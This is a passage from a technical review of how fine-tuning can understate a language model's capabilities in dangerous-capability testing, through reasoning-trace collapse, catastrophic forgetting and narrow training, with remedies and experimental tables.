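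They counted a trace as valid if it was complete, not empty and clearly separate from the answer. The valid reasoning rate is the share of responses with such a trace. In the other responses, the trace was missing, empty (markers with nothing between them) or cut off before the model closed it. They also measured accuracy among only the responses with valid traces. If the valid reasoning rate falls while this accuracy stays high, the model can still reason well but no longer does so reliably.

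The next table compares each model before and after three passes through the data, using the model's default format for examples without traces. Each score comes from 256 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

| Model | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry, valid reasoning | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K, valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9 → 54.1 | 73.0 → 0.0 | 95.3 → 79.5 | 98.4 → 60.2 |
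| Llama-R1-8B | 32.4 → 54.5 | 57.4 → 0.2 | 85.9 → 69.9 | 93.8 → 58.6 |
| Nemotron-7B | 34.0 → 53.5 | 73.0 → 0.0 | 94.5 → 92.4 | 100.0 → 99.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 23.8 → 19.9 | 83.6 → 59.2 | 96.5 → 41.4 | 99.6 → 44.9 |

On chemistry, three of the models stopped reasoning almost completely while their accuracy rose by about 20 points or more, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed the loss of reasoning. Part of Qwen3-8B's gain came from finishing its responses. Before training, 27% of its chemistry responses were truncated, and its accuracy on the rest was 39.6%. Its overall accuracy was 28.9%, which is about 0.730 × 39.6%, so the truncated responses must have scored zero. After training, its accuracy was 54.1%, well above 39.6%, so the model also learned something about the task.

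GSM8K is more worrying, because Qwen3-8B could already do it. After training, it was right 98.4% of the time when it wrote a valid trace. Its accuracy A on the remaining 39.8% of responses follows from the overall score:

$$79.5 = 0.602 \times 98.4 + 0.398 \times A \quad\Rightarrow\quad A \approx 51$$

(Rounding the inputs to 80, 60 and 98 gives 53.) The 39.8% combines truncated traces, which made up 18.2% of all responses, with empty ones, which made up 21.7%, so the error rate of about half on these problems is not the model's error rate when it doesn't reason. If the truncated ones again scored zero, the model was right about 93% of the time when its trace was empty. It was probably writing its steps in the visible answer instead, as the chemistry examples had taught it to, though the problems on which it skipped the trace may also have been easier. Almost all of the 16-point drop therefore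 came from traces that the model started and didn't finish.

Olmo-3-7B's much larger drop on GSM8K also came from unfinished traces. Its prompt format opens the trace automatically, and in nearly all the truncated responses the model ended its output early without closing the trace. Some of these responses may have contained a correct answer that the grader couldn't separate from the reasoning. In Llama-R1-8B, the traces were missing instead of truncated. By the same calculation, the model was right about 61% of the time without a trace and 76% with one.

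The format of the training examples mattered a lot. Qwen3-8B's default format puts an empty reasoning trace before each answer. When Twist and colleagues left out the trace markers, the model still stopped reasoning on chemistry, but its GSM8K accuracy stayed at 96.3%. Llama-R1-8B, by contrast, kept its GSM8K traces only when the examples included empty ones. Even then its accuracy was 70.1%, about the same as when it lost 41% of its traces, so something other than missing traces must have hurt it. Part of the cause may be the general loss of earlier skills, which the next section covers.

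The collapse also appeared in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and at all three learning rates tested, though lower rates slowed it. Training Qwen3-8B on maths problems quickly eliminated valid reasoning on GSM8K, and training on code had its clearest effect on code tasks. This is a problem for capability testing, where testers train the model on the kind of task they want to measure.

### Asking for the reasoning back

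Several studies suggest that a tester who notices that the traces are gone often can't fix the problem by prompting the fine-tuned model to reason.

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, common-sense and maths questions, then prompted them to work step by step. All three models did worse than before on GSM8K, and accuracy fell in many other cases too, most of all for Llama. In one example, the fine-tuned Llama answered a question about an eye infection by repeating almost the same sentence at each step. When asked for direct answers instead, the GPT models generally did better after fine-tuning. We would expect this pattern if training had strengthened direct answering at the expense of reasoning. However, missing steps can't explain every drop, because the GSM8K training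 examples included worked steps after training on bare answers had failed to raise accuracy there.

In the tutoring study *GRADE* (Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-14B judged whether a tutor's reply identified a student's mistake, answering "yes", "no" or "to some extent". The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each label equal weight. Before training, the model scored 0.62 with its reasoning mode off and 0.52 with it on. After LoRA training, it scored 0.72 with reasoning off and 0.22 with it on. Bhalerao and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that the model left its reasoning trace empty, then wrote a free-form solution to the maths problem and gave no label. The 0.22 mostly reflects this formatting failure, so it is a poor measure of how well the model can judge tutors. Adding 1,000 synthetic examples of the rarer labels raised the score with reasoning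 on to 0.72, but it isn't clear why.

In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), the model reads a conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 0.536 macro-F1 with reasoning and 0.096 without, because without reasoning it chose to speak almost every time. Training on the decision alone raised the score without reasoning to 0.620 but lowered the score with reasoning to 0.367. Prompting the trained model to reason, or starting a reasoning trace for it, made its decisions even worse.

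But 0.620, the trained model's score without reasoning, is also the best in that comparison. It is 0.084 higher than the original model's score with reasoning, so testing the trained model without reasoning would have given a better estimate of what it could do. Once a model has learned a task, it may not need a reasoning trace for a decision it can make in one pass. A tester should therefore measure the trained model both with and without reasoning and take the higher score.

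### Changing what the loss counts

The simplest remedy is to stop training the model to produce an empty trace. The training program gives each token a weight m_t, which is 0 for the tokens of the empty trace and 1 for the answer:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The empty trace still appears in the example, but it has zero weight in training. Twist and colleagues tried this and a second version, "response only", which also gives zero weight to the question. They compared both with a more expensive method, in which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini used each question and its answer to write a short trace to go between them. GPT-5-mini produced usable traces for 90% of the examples.

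The table shows accuracy after training, with the valid reasoning rate in brackets.

| Model and task | Standard training | Empty trace masked | Response only | Teacher-written traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 54.1 (0) | 42.8 (81) | 45.1 (83) | 50.8 (99) |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 79.5 (60) | 96.5 (100) | 96.5 (100) | 96.7 (100) |
| Llama-R1-8B, chemistry | 54.5 (0) | 41.8 (62) | 38.9 (54) | 55.3 (98) |
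| Llama-R1-8B, GSM8K | 69.9 (59) | 71.7 (100) | 77.5 (99) | 68.4 (100) |
| Nemotron-7B, chemistry | 53.5 (0) | 44.3 (75) | 50.0 (82) | 44.7 (98) |
| Nemotron-7B, GSM8K | 92.4 (99) | 94.7 (100) | 92.6 (100) | 92.8 (100) |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 19.9 (59) | 20.7 (62) | 31.8 (71) | 10.9 (24) |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 41.4 (45) | 64.8 (69) | 49.8 (53) | 21.1 (22) |

For Qwen3-8B, masking fully restored performance on GSM8K but lowered the chemistry score by about 10 points, mostly because the model went back to writing long traces and left about a sixth of them unfinished. A more basic weakness is that masking trains the model to answer after an empty trace, but at test time it answers after a full one, so some of what it learns may not carry over.

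Training on teacher-written traces kept the reasoning of three models almost intact but made Olmo-3-7B much worse. Olmo left 78% of its GSM8K traces unclosed, although the teacher's traces all had closing markers and Olmo never ran out of space. Twist and colleagues suggest that Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning may interact badly with supervised training, but they didn't test this. Masking did little to help Olmo either. The masked examples contain an empty trace that Olmo's standard examples lack, and including this trace without masking it gave 74.8% on GSM8K, better than any remedy in the table.

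### Training on the model's own traces

The model can also write the reasoning traces itself, as in one round of the expert iteration used to unlock password-locked models. Its correct attempts become demonstrations that include a trace in its own style, so training no longer rewards skipping the trace.

The drawback is that the model trains only on questions it can already answer. Mendi and Bent tried a version that kept the model's own correct traces in the examples but computed the loss only on the final decision. The model still reasoned in about 99% of cases, but its decisions didn't improve.

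Self-distillation avoids this problem by showing the model a demonstration. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses context distillation with a different prompt for every question. The teacher gets a prompt with a demonstrated answer and an instruction to respond in its own way and include its thinking. The student sees only the question and writes the practice responses itself, as in Ye and colleagues' version.

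They tested it by training Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions without reasoning traces.

| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.2 | 4,612 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 23.5 | 3,273 |
| After self-distillation | 43.7 | 4,180 |

A tester who used only ordinary fine-tuning would have rated the model below its ability before training, and about 20 points below what it could reach with the same data. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and it depends on the model's ability to learn from its prompt. In another experiment, a 3-billion-weight model did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning.

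The student copies how the teacher reasons as well as what it concludes. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 students often began to reason even with their reasoning mode switched off if the teacher had reasoned during training. They rarely did so if the teacher had answered directly.

This can backfire when the teacher is given too much information. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026), the teacher had the full solution to each maths problem in its prompt. All five reasoning models tested got worse at competition maths, by between 0.8 and 6.4 points. A teacher with the solution doesn't need to reconsider its steps, so it gives low probability to words like "wait" and "maybe", and the student learns to use them less. But the student has to catch its own mistakes without the solution. Giving the teacher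 only the final answer did less harm.

Kaur and colleagues checked that the extra information caused the harm. Training a small Qwen model with a larger teacher that didn't have the solution raised its average from 37.2% to 39.2%, while training it with the same teacher given the solution lowered the average to 35.0%. The harm appeared mainly when the models could write more than 30,000 tokens. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. That may be why Shenfeld and colleagues saw a gain, since their model's responses averaged under 5,000 tokens.

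### Rewarding the answer and leaving the trace free

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem differently. According to *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025), supervised training on reasoning needs a question, a trace and an answer, while reinforcement learning needs only the question and the answer. It rewards any trace that leads to the right answer, so training raises the full sum over traces given at the start of this section, which is what the test measures.

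*No Labels, No Problem* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on approved outputs. Qwen3-8B wrote programs to answer questions about images, and an automatic checker scored the programs. Fine-tuning on high-scoring programs gave 38.3% and 64.5% on two reasoning benchmarks, while reinforcement learning with the same checker gave 44.0% and 69.5%. The two methods were nearly level on a simpler counting task.

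Reinforcement learning can also repair damage from bad demonstrations. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K solutions with deliberate errors. The model's chance of solving a problem within two attempts was 43.6% after training on correct solutions, but averaged 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. After reinforcement learning, it was about 60% in both cases. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations reached 35.0%, but with eight made-up sums with wrong answers as demonstrations, such as 655 + 115 = 26, it reached 69.3%. Eight correct sums gave 60.9%, so the exact figures probably depend a good deal on chance. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learned the form of a solution from demonstrations and learned to reason correctly from rewards.

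The corrupted examples still had written steps, however. A model that has stopped writing traces altogether is harder to repair, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen traces that the model sometimes writes. A tester would do better to start from the original model than to try to repair one whose valid reasoning rate is zero.

A model still learns nothing through reinforcement learning from questions on which every attempt fails, and Mendi and Bent had this problem with the conversation task. The model scored 0.536 before training and 0.520 and 0.549 after two versions of reinforcement learning, which is within the normal variation between runs. Increasing the useful training signal by an estimated five to ten times didn't help.

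### Weight search or the choice of target?

The best evidence that the training target is the problem comes from Qwen3-8B. Standard and masked training used the same model, examples, adapter size and number of steps, and differed only in that masked training left the empty trace out of the loss. GSM8K accuracy was 79.5% with standard training and 96.5% with masked training. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion, since its two methods used the same medical data and finished 20 points apart. In both experiments, gradient descent could reach good weights once the target stopped penalising reasoning. Under the earlier three-part split, the objective caused these drops in performance, and more data or a better optimiser wouldn't remove them.

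Answer-only training is a weak argument against weight search in general, but it is a strong reason not to treat any fine-tuned score as the most a model can do. Using its ordinary reasoning and no special prompt, the original Qwen3-8B scored 16 points higher on GSM8K than it did after standard fine-tuning, and the original Olmo scored 8 points higher on medical questions. A tester can catch failures like these by also scoring the original model and checking how often the trained one still reasons.

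A run that improves the score but stops short of what the model could do is harder to detect. Qwen3-8B gained 25 points on chemistry while losing all its traces, and that result doesn't show whether a better target would have gained more. Training on teacher-written traces didn't beat it, which is mildly reassuring. But the same remedy halved Olmo's GSM8K score, so its failure is little evidence about other remedies. Such shortfalls are hardest to detect on hard tasks where nobody can supply a good trace and the model almost never succeeds by itself.

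## Forgetting other skills during fine-tuning

Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during training on a new task, may explain why Llama-R1-8B got worse at GSM8K even when it kept its reasoning traces.

Forgetting happens because different skills share the same weights. Let L_A be the loss on the training task and L_B the loss on another skill, such as using a search tool. A gradient descent step with learning rate η changes the weights by −η∇L_A, which changes the other loss by about

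$$L_B(\theta - \eta \nabla L_A) - L_B(\theta) \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

The step also improves tool use if the two gradients point in similar directions, and makes it worse if they point in opposing directions. The training loss doesn't include L_B, so nothing in it corrects for the decline.

Changes that look harmless in this approximation can still add up. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, show that after a small change in the weights, the model's outputs on an earlier task diverge from its old outputs by about

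$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\theta - \theta_0)^{\top} F\, (\theta - \theta_0)$$

The matrix F, called the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the outputs on the earlier task are to changing the weights in each direction. Moving the weights twice as far in a sensitive direction causes four times the divergence. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) likewise attributes the damage to weight changes that contribute little to the training task but accumulate in directions that other abilities depend on. In 13 of its 14 fine-tuning runs, the score on at least one benchmark collapsed.

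The training loss protects any skill that the training examples require, because losing that skill would raise the loss. The risk for elicitation is that the model loses skills that the evaluation requires but the training examples don't.

### Tasks that need several skills at once

Suppose a tester is evaluating whether an AI agent can break into a test computer. The agent has to follow the instructions, call its tools in the right format and recover when a command fails. Fine-tuning the model on written questions about computer security may improve its knowledge but damage its ability to call tools. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so it can't erase any of these skills.

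*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Eight had trained on maths, eight on code and three on estimating the nutrients in meals. Scores on general skills, such as following instructions, fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Some tests required a new skill and an old one in the same answer. For example, MathIF combines maths problems with formatting rules. One fine-tuned model solved a problem correctly but broke a lowercase rule by writing a capital R.

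| Test and what it measures | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Original model, shown the fine-tuned model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathIF, correct answer | 40.6 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| MathIF, follows the format (strict score) | 50.1 | 21.3 | 45.8 |
| Coding problems, program works | 17.3 | 53.8 | 51.2 |
| Coding problems, exactly three comment lines | 31.5 | 19.1 | 31.1 |
| Meals described in other languages, replies in the same language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

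If solving the problem and following the format were independent, the original model would do both on about 20% of the MathIF problems (0.406 × 0.501) and the fine-tuned model on about 14%. So fine-tuning could make the overall result worse even though it raised maths accuracy by 24 points. On the coding problems, the same calculation gives a rise from about 5% to 10%, because the gain in coding outweighs the loss in following instructions.

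For the last column, Tang and colleagues gave the original model each question along with the fine-tuned model's answer, and told it to treat the answer as helpful unless it contained concrete errors. This recovered most of both skills. On MathIF, the estimated rate of doing both rises to 29%, higher than for either model alone. This result isn't a direct counterexample to the dominance claim, because each prompt contains a new hint from a fine-tuned model. But a tester who measured only the fine-tuned model would underestimate what someone could do with both models.

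### Skills that remain in the weights

A fine-tuned model that fails at an old task may have lost the skill, or may still have it but no longer use it. In 2023, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan explained some forgetting as a change in which task the model infers from its input. After fine-tuning, the model tends to treat other inputs as examples of the fine-tuning task. They found that rewording a prompt to be less like the fine-tuning data recovered the skill, so the weights must still have contained it.

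Later experiments support this explanation. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) reports that one model originally described a photo as "A white bed with a tan headboard and white pillows." After training on a narrow counting task, it answered "There is 1 pillows in this image." After further training on questions about pathology images, it described the bed again. The pathology questions can hardly have taught it about beds, so it must have kept that knowledge throughout.

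In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long an unused skill lasts. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each symbol had six interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three. The models soon stopped producing the other three. But when one of the missing expansions appeared earlier in a text, the models still interpreted it correctly and used it to predict what came next. This ability began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

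The two losses seem to have different causes. The models stop using an expansion because the gradient consistently pushes them away from it, which moves the weights a distance proportional to ηt in t steps. Their internal representations fade because random differences between batches make the weights drift, and random drift covers a distance proportional only to η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore

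$$t_{\text{suppress}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{erase}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

Luo, Lee and colleagues confirmed both relationships by varying the learning rate. A tester can therefore reduce the damage by training for ten times as many steps at a tenth of the learning rate. This should produce about the same new behaviour with about a third as much random drift (1/√10).

They found a similar pattern in an eight-layer transformer that learned English and French and then trained only on English. Its French output stopped well before the hundredth step, but its representations of French deteriorated only after about 100 steps. When French was added back to the training data before that point, the model recovered the language immediately, but afterwards it relearned French much more slowly. The number of steps will differ for other models, and in tests on two larger coding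 models the pattern appeared only in some cases.

If a fine-tuned model fails a test but still has the skill, a different prompt may bring the skill out. If training has erased the skill, the tester needs an earlier copy of the weights or a gentler training run.

### Training fewer numbers

LoRA restricts how the weights can change, so it might limit forgetting. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-2-7B in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained the model on code or maths, using either billions of tokens of ordinary text or a smaller set of questions with answers. They measured learning with the HumanEval coding benchmark and GSM8K, and forgetting with the average score on three benchmarks of common sense and school science.

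| Training data (LoRA rank) | New skill, full fine-tuning | New skill, LoRA | Other skills, full fine-tuning | Other skills, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, ordinary text (256) | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, questions and answers (64) | 49.7 | 41.7 | 41.4 | 50.9 |
| Maths, ordinary text (256) | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Maths, questions and answers (256) | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

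The scores in a row can come from different points in training. On code, LoRA scored 7 to 10 points higher than full fine-tuning on the other skills but learned less. Raising LoRA's rank to 256 on the coding questions closed the gap in learning (49.8% for LoRA, 49.7% for full fine-tuning), and LoRA still forgot less. On maths, LoRA had almost no advantage. The maths web pages caused the least forgetting of the four datasets, and Biderman and colleagues note that these pages are mostly English sentences. This fits the mechanism above, because predicting ordinary English text exercises many of the model's other skills.

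*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning even when both fit the training task equally well, so the protection doesn't come only from learning less. But at large learning rates, LoRA could forget more than full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues recommend the highest learning rate at which LoRA training stays stable, typically about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A tester who uses that rate to teach the model as much as possible may therefore lose much of LoRA's protection against forgetting.

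### Penalising divergence from the original model

A tester can also add a term to the loss that holds the model's outputs near their starting point. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes a penalty of this kind, for models fine-tuned on ten sentence templates with an invented verb, "blorked":

$$\text{Loss} = L_{CE} + \lambda \sum_{s \in S} \sum_{t \in s} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta}(t) \,\big\|\, p_{\theta_0}(t)\big)$$

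L_CE is the ordinary loss on the demonstrations. The second term compares the fine-tuned model's predictions with the original model's at every position t in a set of sentences S, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty takes extra compute, because the training program also has to run the original model on these sentences. It can also slow learning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) used a related penalty on the adapter's weights, which preserved roughly 4 percentage points more of the earlier skills than plain LoRA. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting but also led to less or slower learning.

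The cost can be especially high for a hidden ability. Suppose the penalty applies to the evaluation task's own questions, and reinforcement learning maximises the success rate minus λ times the divergence. If the original model succeeds with probability p₀, the best possible success rate under this objective is

$$q = \frac{p_0\, e^{1/\lambda}}{p_0\, e^{1/\lambda} + 1 - p_0}$$

With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, an ability that appears in 5% of attempts can rise to 99.9%, but one that appears once in 100,000 attempts can reach only 18%, even with perfect training. With λ = 0.05, both can exceed 99.9%. A tester who sets λ too high could therefore mistake the effect of the penalty for a limit on the model's ability. These percentages follow from a standard result that Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues use in their work on self-distillation.

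It is better to apply the penalty to inputs that exercise the other skills. Luo, Wang and colleagues trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence, including navigation and reading financial charts. They found that the usual penalty in GRPO, which measures how far the model has diverged from the old one on the current training task, didn't prevent forgetting and made the new tasks harder to learn. Keeping the divergence small on the earlier tasks does limit forgetting, because Pinsker's inequality bounds how much the average reward on those tasks can change while the outputs stay close to the old ones.

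To penalise that divergence from the original model, a tester would need prompts for skills such as calling tools. The tester wouldn't need correct answers, because the original model's outputs serve as the target. But it is hard to know in advance which skills the evaluation will need.

### Training on the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning is on-policy: the model trains on outputs it has just written, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually uses outputs from another source. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much each method forgets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. The reward in reinforcement learning depended only on whether the answer was correct, with no penalty for diverging from the original model. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including common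 sense, coding and following instructions.

Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left the other scores almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new task, but only with substantial forgetting. The contrast was greatest on maths, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the other benchmarks.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that they could predict forgetting from how far the trained model had moved from the original on the new task's questions:

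$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\, p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A curve based on this number explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy problem and 71% in the language models. In the toy problem, the size of the weight change was a much poorer predictor, explaining 34% to 58% depending on the measure.

The toy problem also helps explain why reinforcement learning moves less. A small network had to label pictures of digits as even or odd, and for an even digit, any even label counted as correct. Suppose the original network sees a 4 and gives the label "4" a probability of 60%, "2" nearly 10%, "0" only 0.1% and the odd labels 30%. Reinforcement learning samples these labels and reinforces the correct ones, which raises "4" and "2" roughly in proportion, to about 86% and 14%. In general, if R(y) is 1 for a correct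 output and 0 otherwise, the always-correct distribution closest to the original is

$$q(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,R(y)}{\sum_{y'} p_0(y')\,R(y')}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_0) = -\ln \sum_{y} p_0(y)\,R(y)$$

Here the divergence is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36. Demonstrations that label every even digit "0" are also correct, but matching them would take a divergence of −ln 0.001 ≈ 6.9. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal proved that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient reinforcement learning converges to the closest always-correct solution. (The proof measures divergence in the reverse order from their predictor, but in the toy problem the reverse order predicted forgetting nearly as well.)

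In the toy problem, supervised training on the closest correct labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the advantage isn't specific to reinforcement learning. A tester who can choose among several correct demonstrations should therefore prefer those to which the original model assigns high probability.

How often the model generates new training examples also seems to affect forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that supervised training on the model's own outputs reduced forgetting if the model generated new outputs at the start of each pass through the data. Training only on outputs from the original model caused severe forgetting. This is surprising, because the original model's correct outputs are samples from the closest distribution in the formula above. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed sample makes the model memorise particular answers instead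 of learning the distribution behind them.

Self-distillation can keep a fine-tuned model close to the original when the tester has demonstrations but no grader. In their tool-use experiment, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the training examples without demonstrations and 100% when its prompt included the relevant demonstration. The student learns from this prompted model, which was closer to the original than a model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. The prompted model diverged from the original by 0.68 nats (the unit for divergence with natural logarithms), compared with 1.26 for the fine-tuned model.

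They then trained one model on tool use, science and medicine in sequence. With self-distillation, it improved at each new skill and kept the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved on to the next. Training an ordinary fine-tuned model to match the original on general prompts restored only part of what it had lost. Self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and did not prevent all forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) shows that a teacher diverges more than its success rate requires if it changes the relative probabilities among correct answers or among wrong ones. If divergence predicts forgetting, this extra divergence adds to the forgetting.

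More recent work casts doubt on how much protection on-policy training provides. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small Llama models to match larger ones, separately varying the source of the training outputs, the order of the distributions in the divergence, and the learning rate. At the lower learning rate, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The source of the outputs made little difference. With one order of the distributions, the models learned the new task just as well at the lower rate.

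These results conflict with *RL's Razor* less than they seem to. Piskorz and colleagues used the same teacher whichever model wrote the outputs, so training always pulled the student towards the same distribution. *RL's Razor* compared methods that pulled the model towards different distributions, and it too concluded that the distribution matters more than the algorithm. But Luo, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also caused substantial forgetting over five tasks, which they had chosen partly because the model was unfamiliar with them. A tester therefore can't assume that a model has kept its other skills just because it was trained with reinforcement learning.

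### Measuring control tasks before and after

Forgetting can also make a test measure something the tester did not intend. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on harmless data and then asked them 1,840 questions that sought harmful information or advice. When they used a dataset of multiple-choice science questions for the fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on such questions rose from 78% to 87%, but the share of its answers to the safety questions that an automated judge marked as harmful also rose, from 27% to 49%. For Qwen3-8B, that share rose from 7% to 36%.

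Training on multiple-choice or yes/no questions had led the models to answer many of the safety questions incoherently, often with a single letter. The judge marked many of these answers as unsafe, so the higher rate of unsafe answers doesn't necessarily mean the models had become more willing to help with harmful requests. A tester looking for a dangerous ability could make the opposite mistake and take an incoherent answer as evidence that the model doesn't know how to help. To catch such answers, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability.

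The more general check is to give the original and fine-tuned models the same control tasks, with the same prompts and settings. For the agent in the hacking evaluation, these could include calling a tool in a specified format, following a list of instructions, recovering from a failed command, and a few unrelated tasks. Evaluators should look at each score separately, because an average over many benchmarks can hide a collapse on one. At least one control should combine several skills, as MathIF does.

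A small drop in accuracy after fine-tuning may be due to chance. If the original and fine-tuned models are each tested on 500 independent questions and accuracy is near 70%, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points, so a drop of less than 6 points is weak evidence of forgetting. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces this error, because some questions are easy or hard for both.

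If a control score clearly falls, the tester can reword the prompt or add worked examples to see whether the fine-tuned model still has the skill. The tester can also train the model on that skill for a few steps. Quick recovery suggests that the model had only stopped using the skill, as when Luo, Lee and colleagues' model immediately recovered its French. If neither method restores the skill, the tester can repeat the fine-tuning with a lower learning rate or with examples that exercise the skill, and should not treat the damaged model's score as an upper bound.

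## Training on tasks narrower than the evaluation

The dominance claim assumes that the tester fine-tunes the model on the task being evaluated. For a dangerous or difficult task, there may be too few examples to train on. A tester might have only five realistic exercises in which an agent breaks into a company's network, each taking an expert days, but thousands of short security puzzles with known answers. The obvious plan is to train on the puzzles and hope that the improvement carries over to the exercises. If it doesn't, someone who later finds a good prompt for the real task could get better performance from the original model than the tester got from the fine-tuned one.

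Training and evaluation tasks can differ in subject, as when a tester trains a model on chemistry questions to measure its ability in virology. They can differ in difficulty or length, as when training problems take four steps and evaluation problems take sixteen. They can also differ in the form of interaction. A model might train on single written answers, then have to run commands, read the results and decide what to do next in the evaluation. In the network example, the tasks differ in both length and form.

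### How narrow training distorts features

Narrow training can make a model worse on unfamiliar inputs even if the model fits the training data perfectly. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains one way this happens, using a two-layer linear network. The first layer, B, turns an input x into features Bx. The output layer, v, combines the features into a prediction vᵀBx. Pretraining has produced a good B, while v is new and starts at zero or at random.

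Let the rows of X be the training inputs and Y the correct outputs. For the squared loss L = ‖XBᵀv − Y‖², the gradients are

$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^{\top}v - Y)^{\top}X, \qquad \nabla_v L = 2\,B X^{\top}(XB^{\top}v - Y)$$

If an input u is perpendicular to every training input, then Xu = 0, and so (∇_B L)u = 0. Training changes the features of the training inputs but never those of u. The output layer adapts to the changed features, and the network then applies that same layer to u.

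For example, suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, pretraining has found the ideal features B = (1, 1), and v starts at 0. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with output 1. Gradient descent raises v and b₁, the first entry of B, together until their product is 1. With very small steps, it keeps v² − b₁² constant, so it stops at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The prediction for (1, 0) is right, but the prediction for (0, 1) is 0.79 instead of 1. Training v alone would have given v = 1 and the right answer for both inputs.

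Kumar and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this kind of error stays above zero throughout fine-tuning even when the pretrained features are perfect, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. In the example, v rises from 0 to 0.79 and never reaches 1.

Their remedy is to train the output layer first, with the features frozen, and then train all the weights. The output layer then starts the second stage close to a good solution, so the features need to change less. They tested this on image classifiers, measuring accuracy on images like the training images and on unfamiliar ones.

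| Training images → unfamiliar images | All weights | Output layer only | Output layer first, then all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches → photos, clip art and paintings | 84.5 → 55.5 | 89.4 → 79.7 | 91.6 → 80.7 |
| Satellite images of North America → Africa and Europe | 56.5 → 32.0 | 49.1 → 36.6 | 51.8 → 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) → a close imitation of it | 97.3 → 92.3 | 91.8 → 82.7 | 97.5 → 93.5 |
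| Average over all datasets | 85.1 → 59.3 | 82.9 → 66.2 | 85.7 → 68.9 |

On average, training all the weights scored 2 points higher than training only the output layer on familiar images, but 7 points lower on unfamiliar ones. It scored lower on eight of the ten unfamiliar datasets, and the other two closely resembled the training data. Choosing the learning rate and stopping point by the scores on unfamiliar images narrowed the gap only slightly, to 61.3% for training all the weights and 67.1% for training only the output layer.

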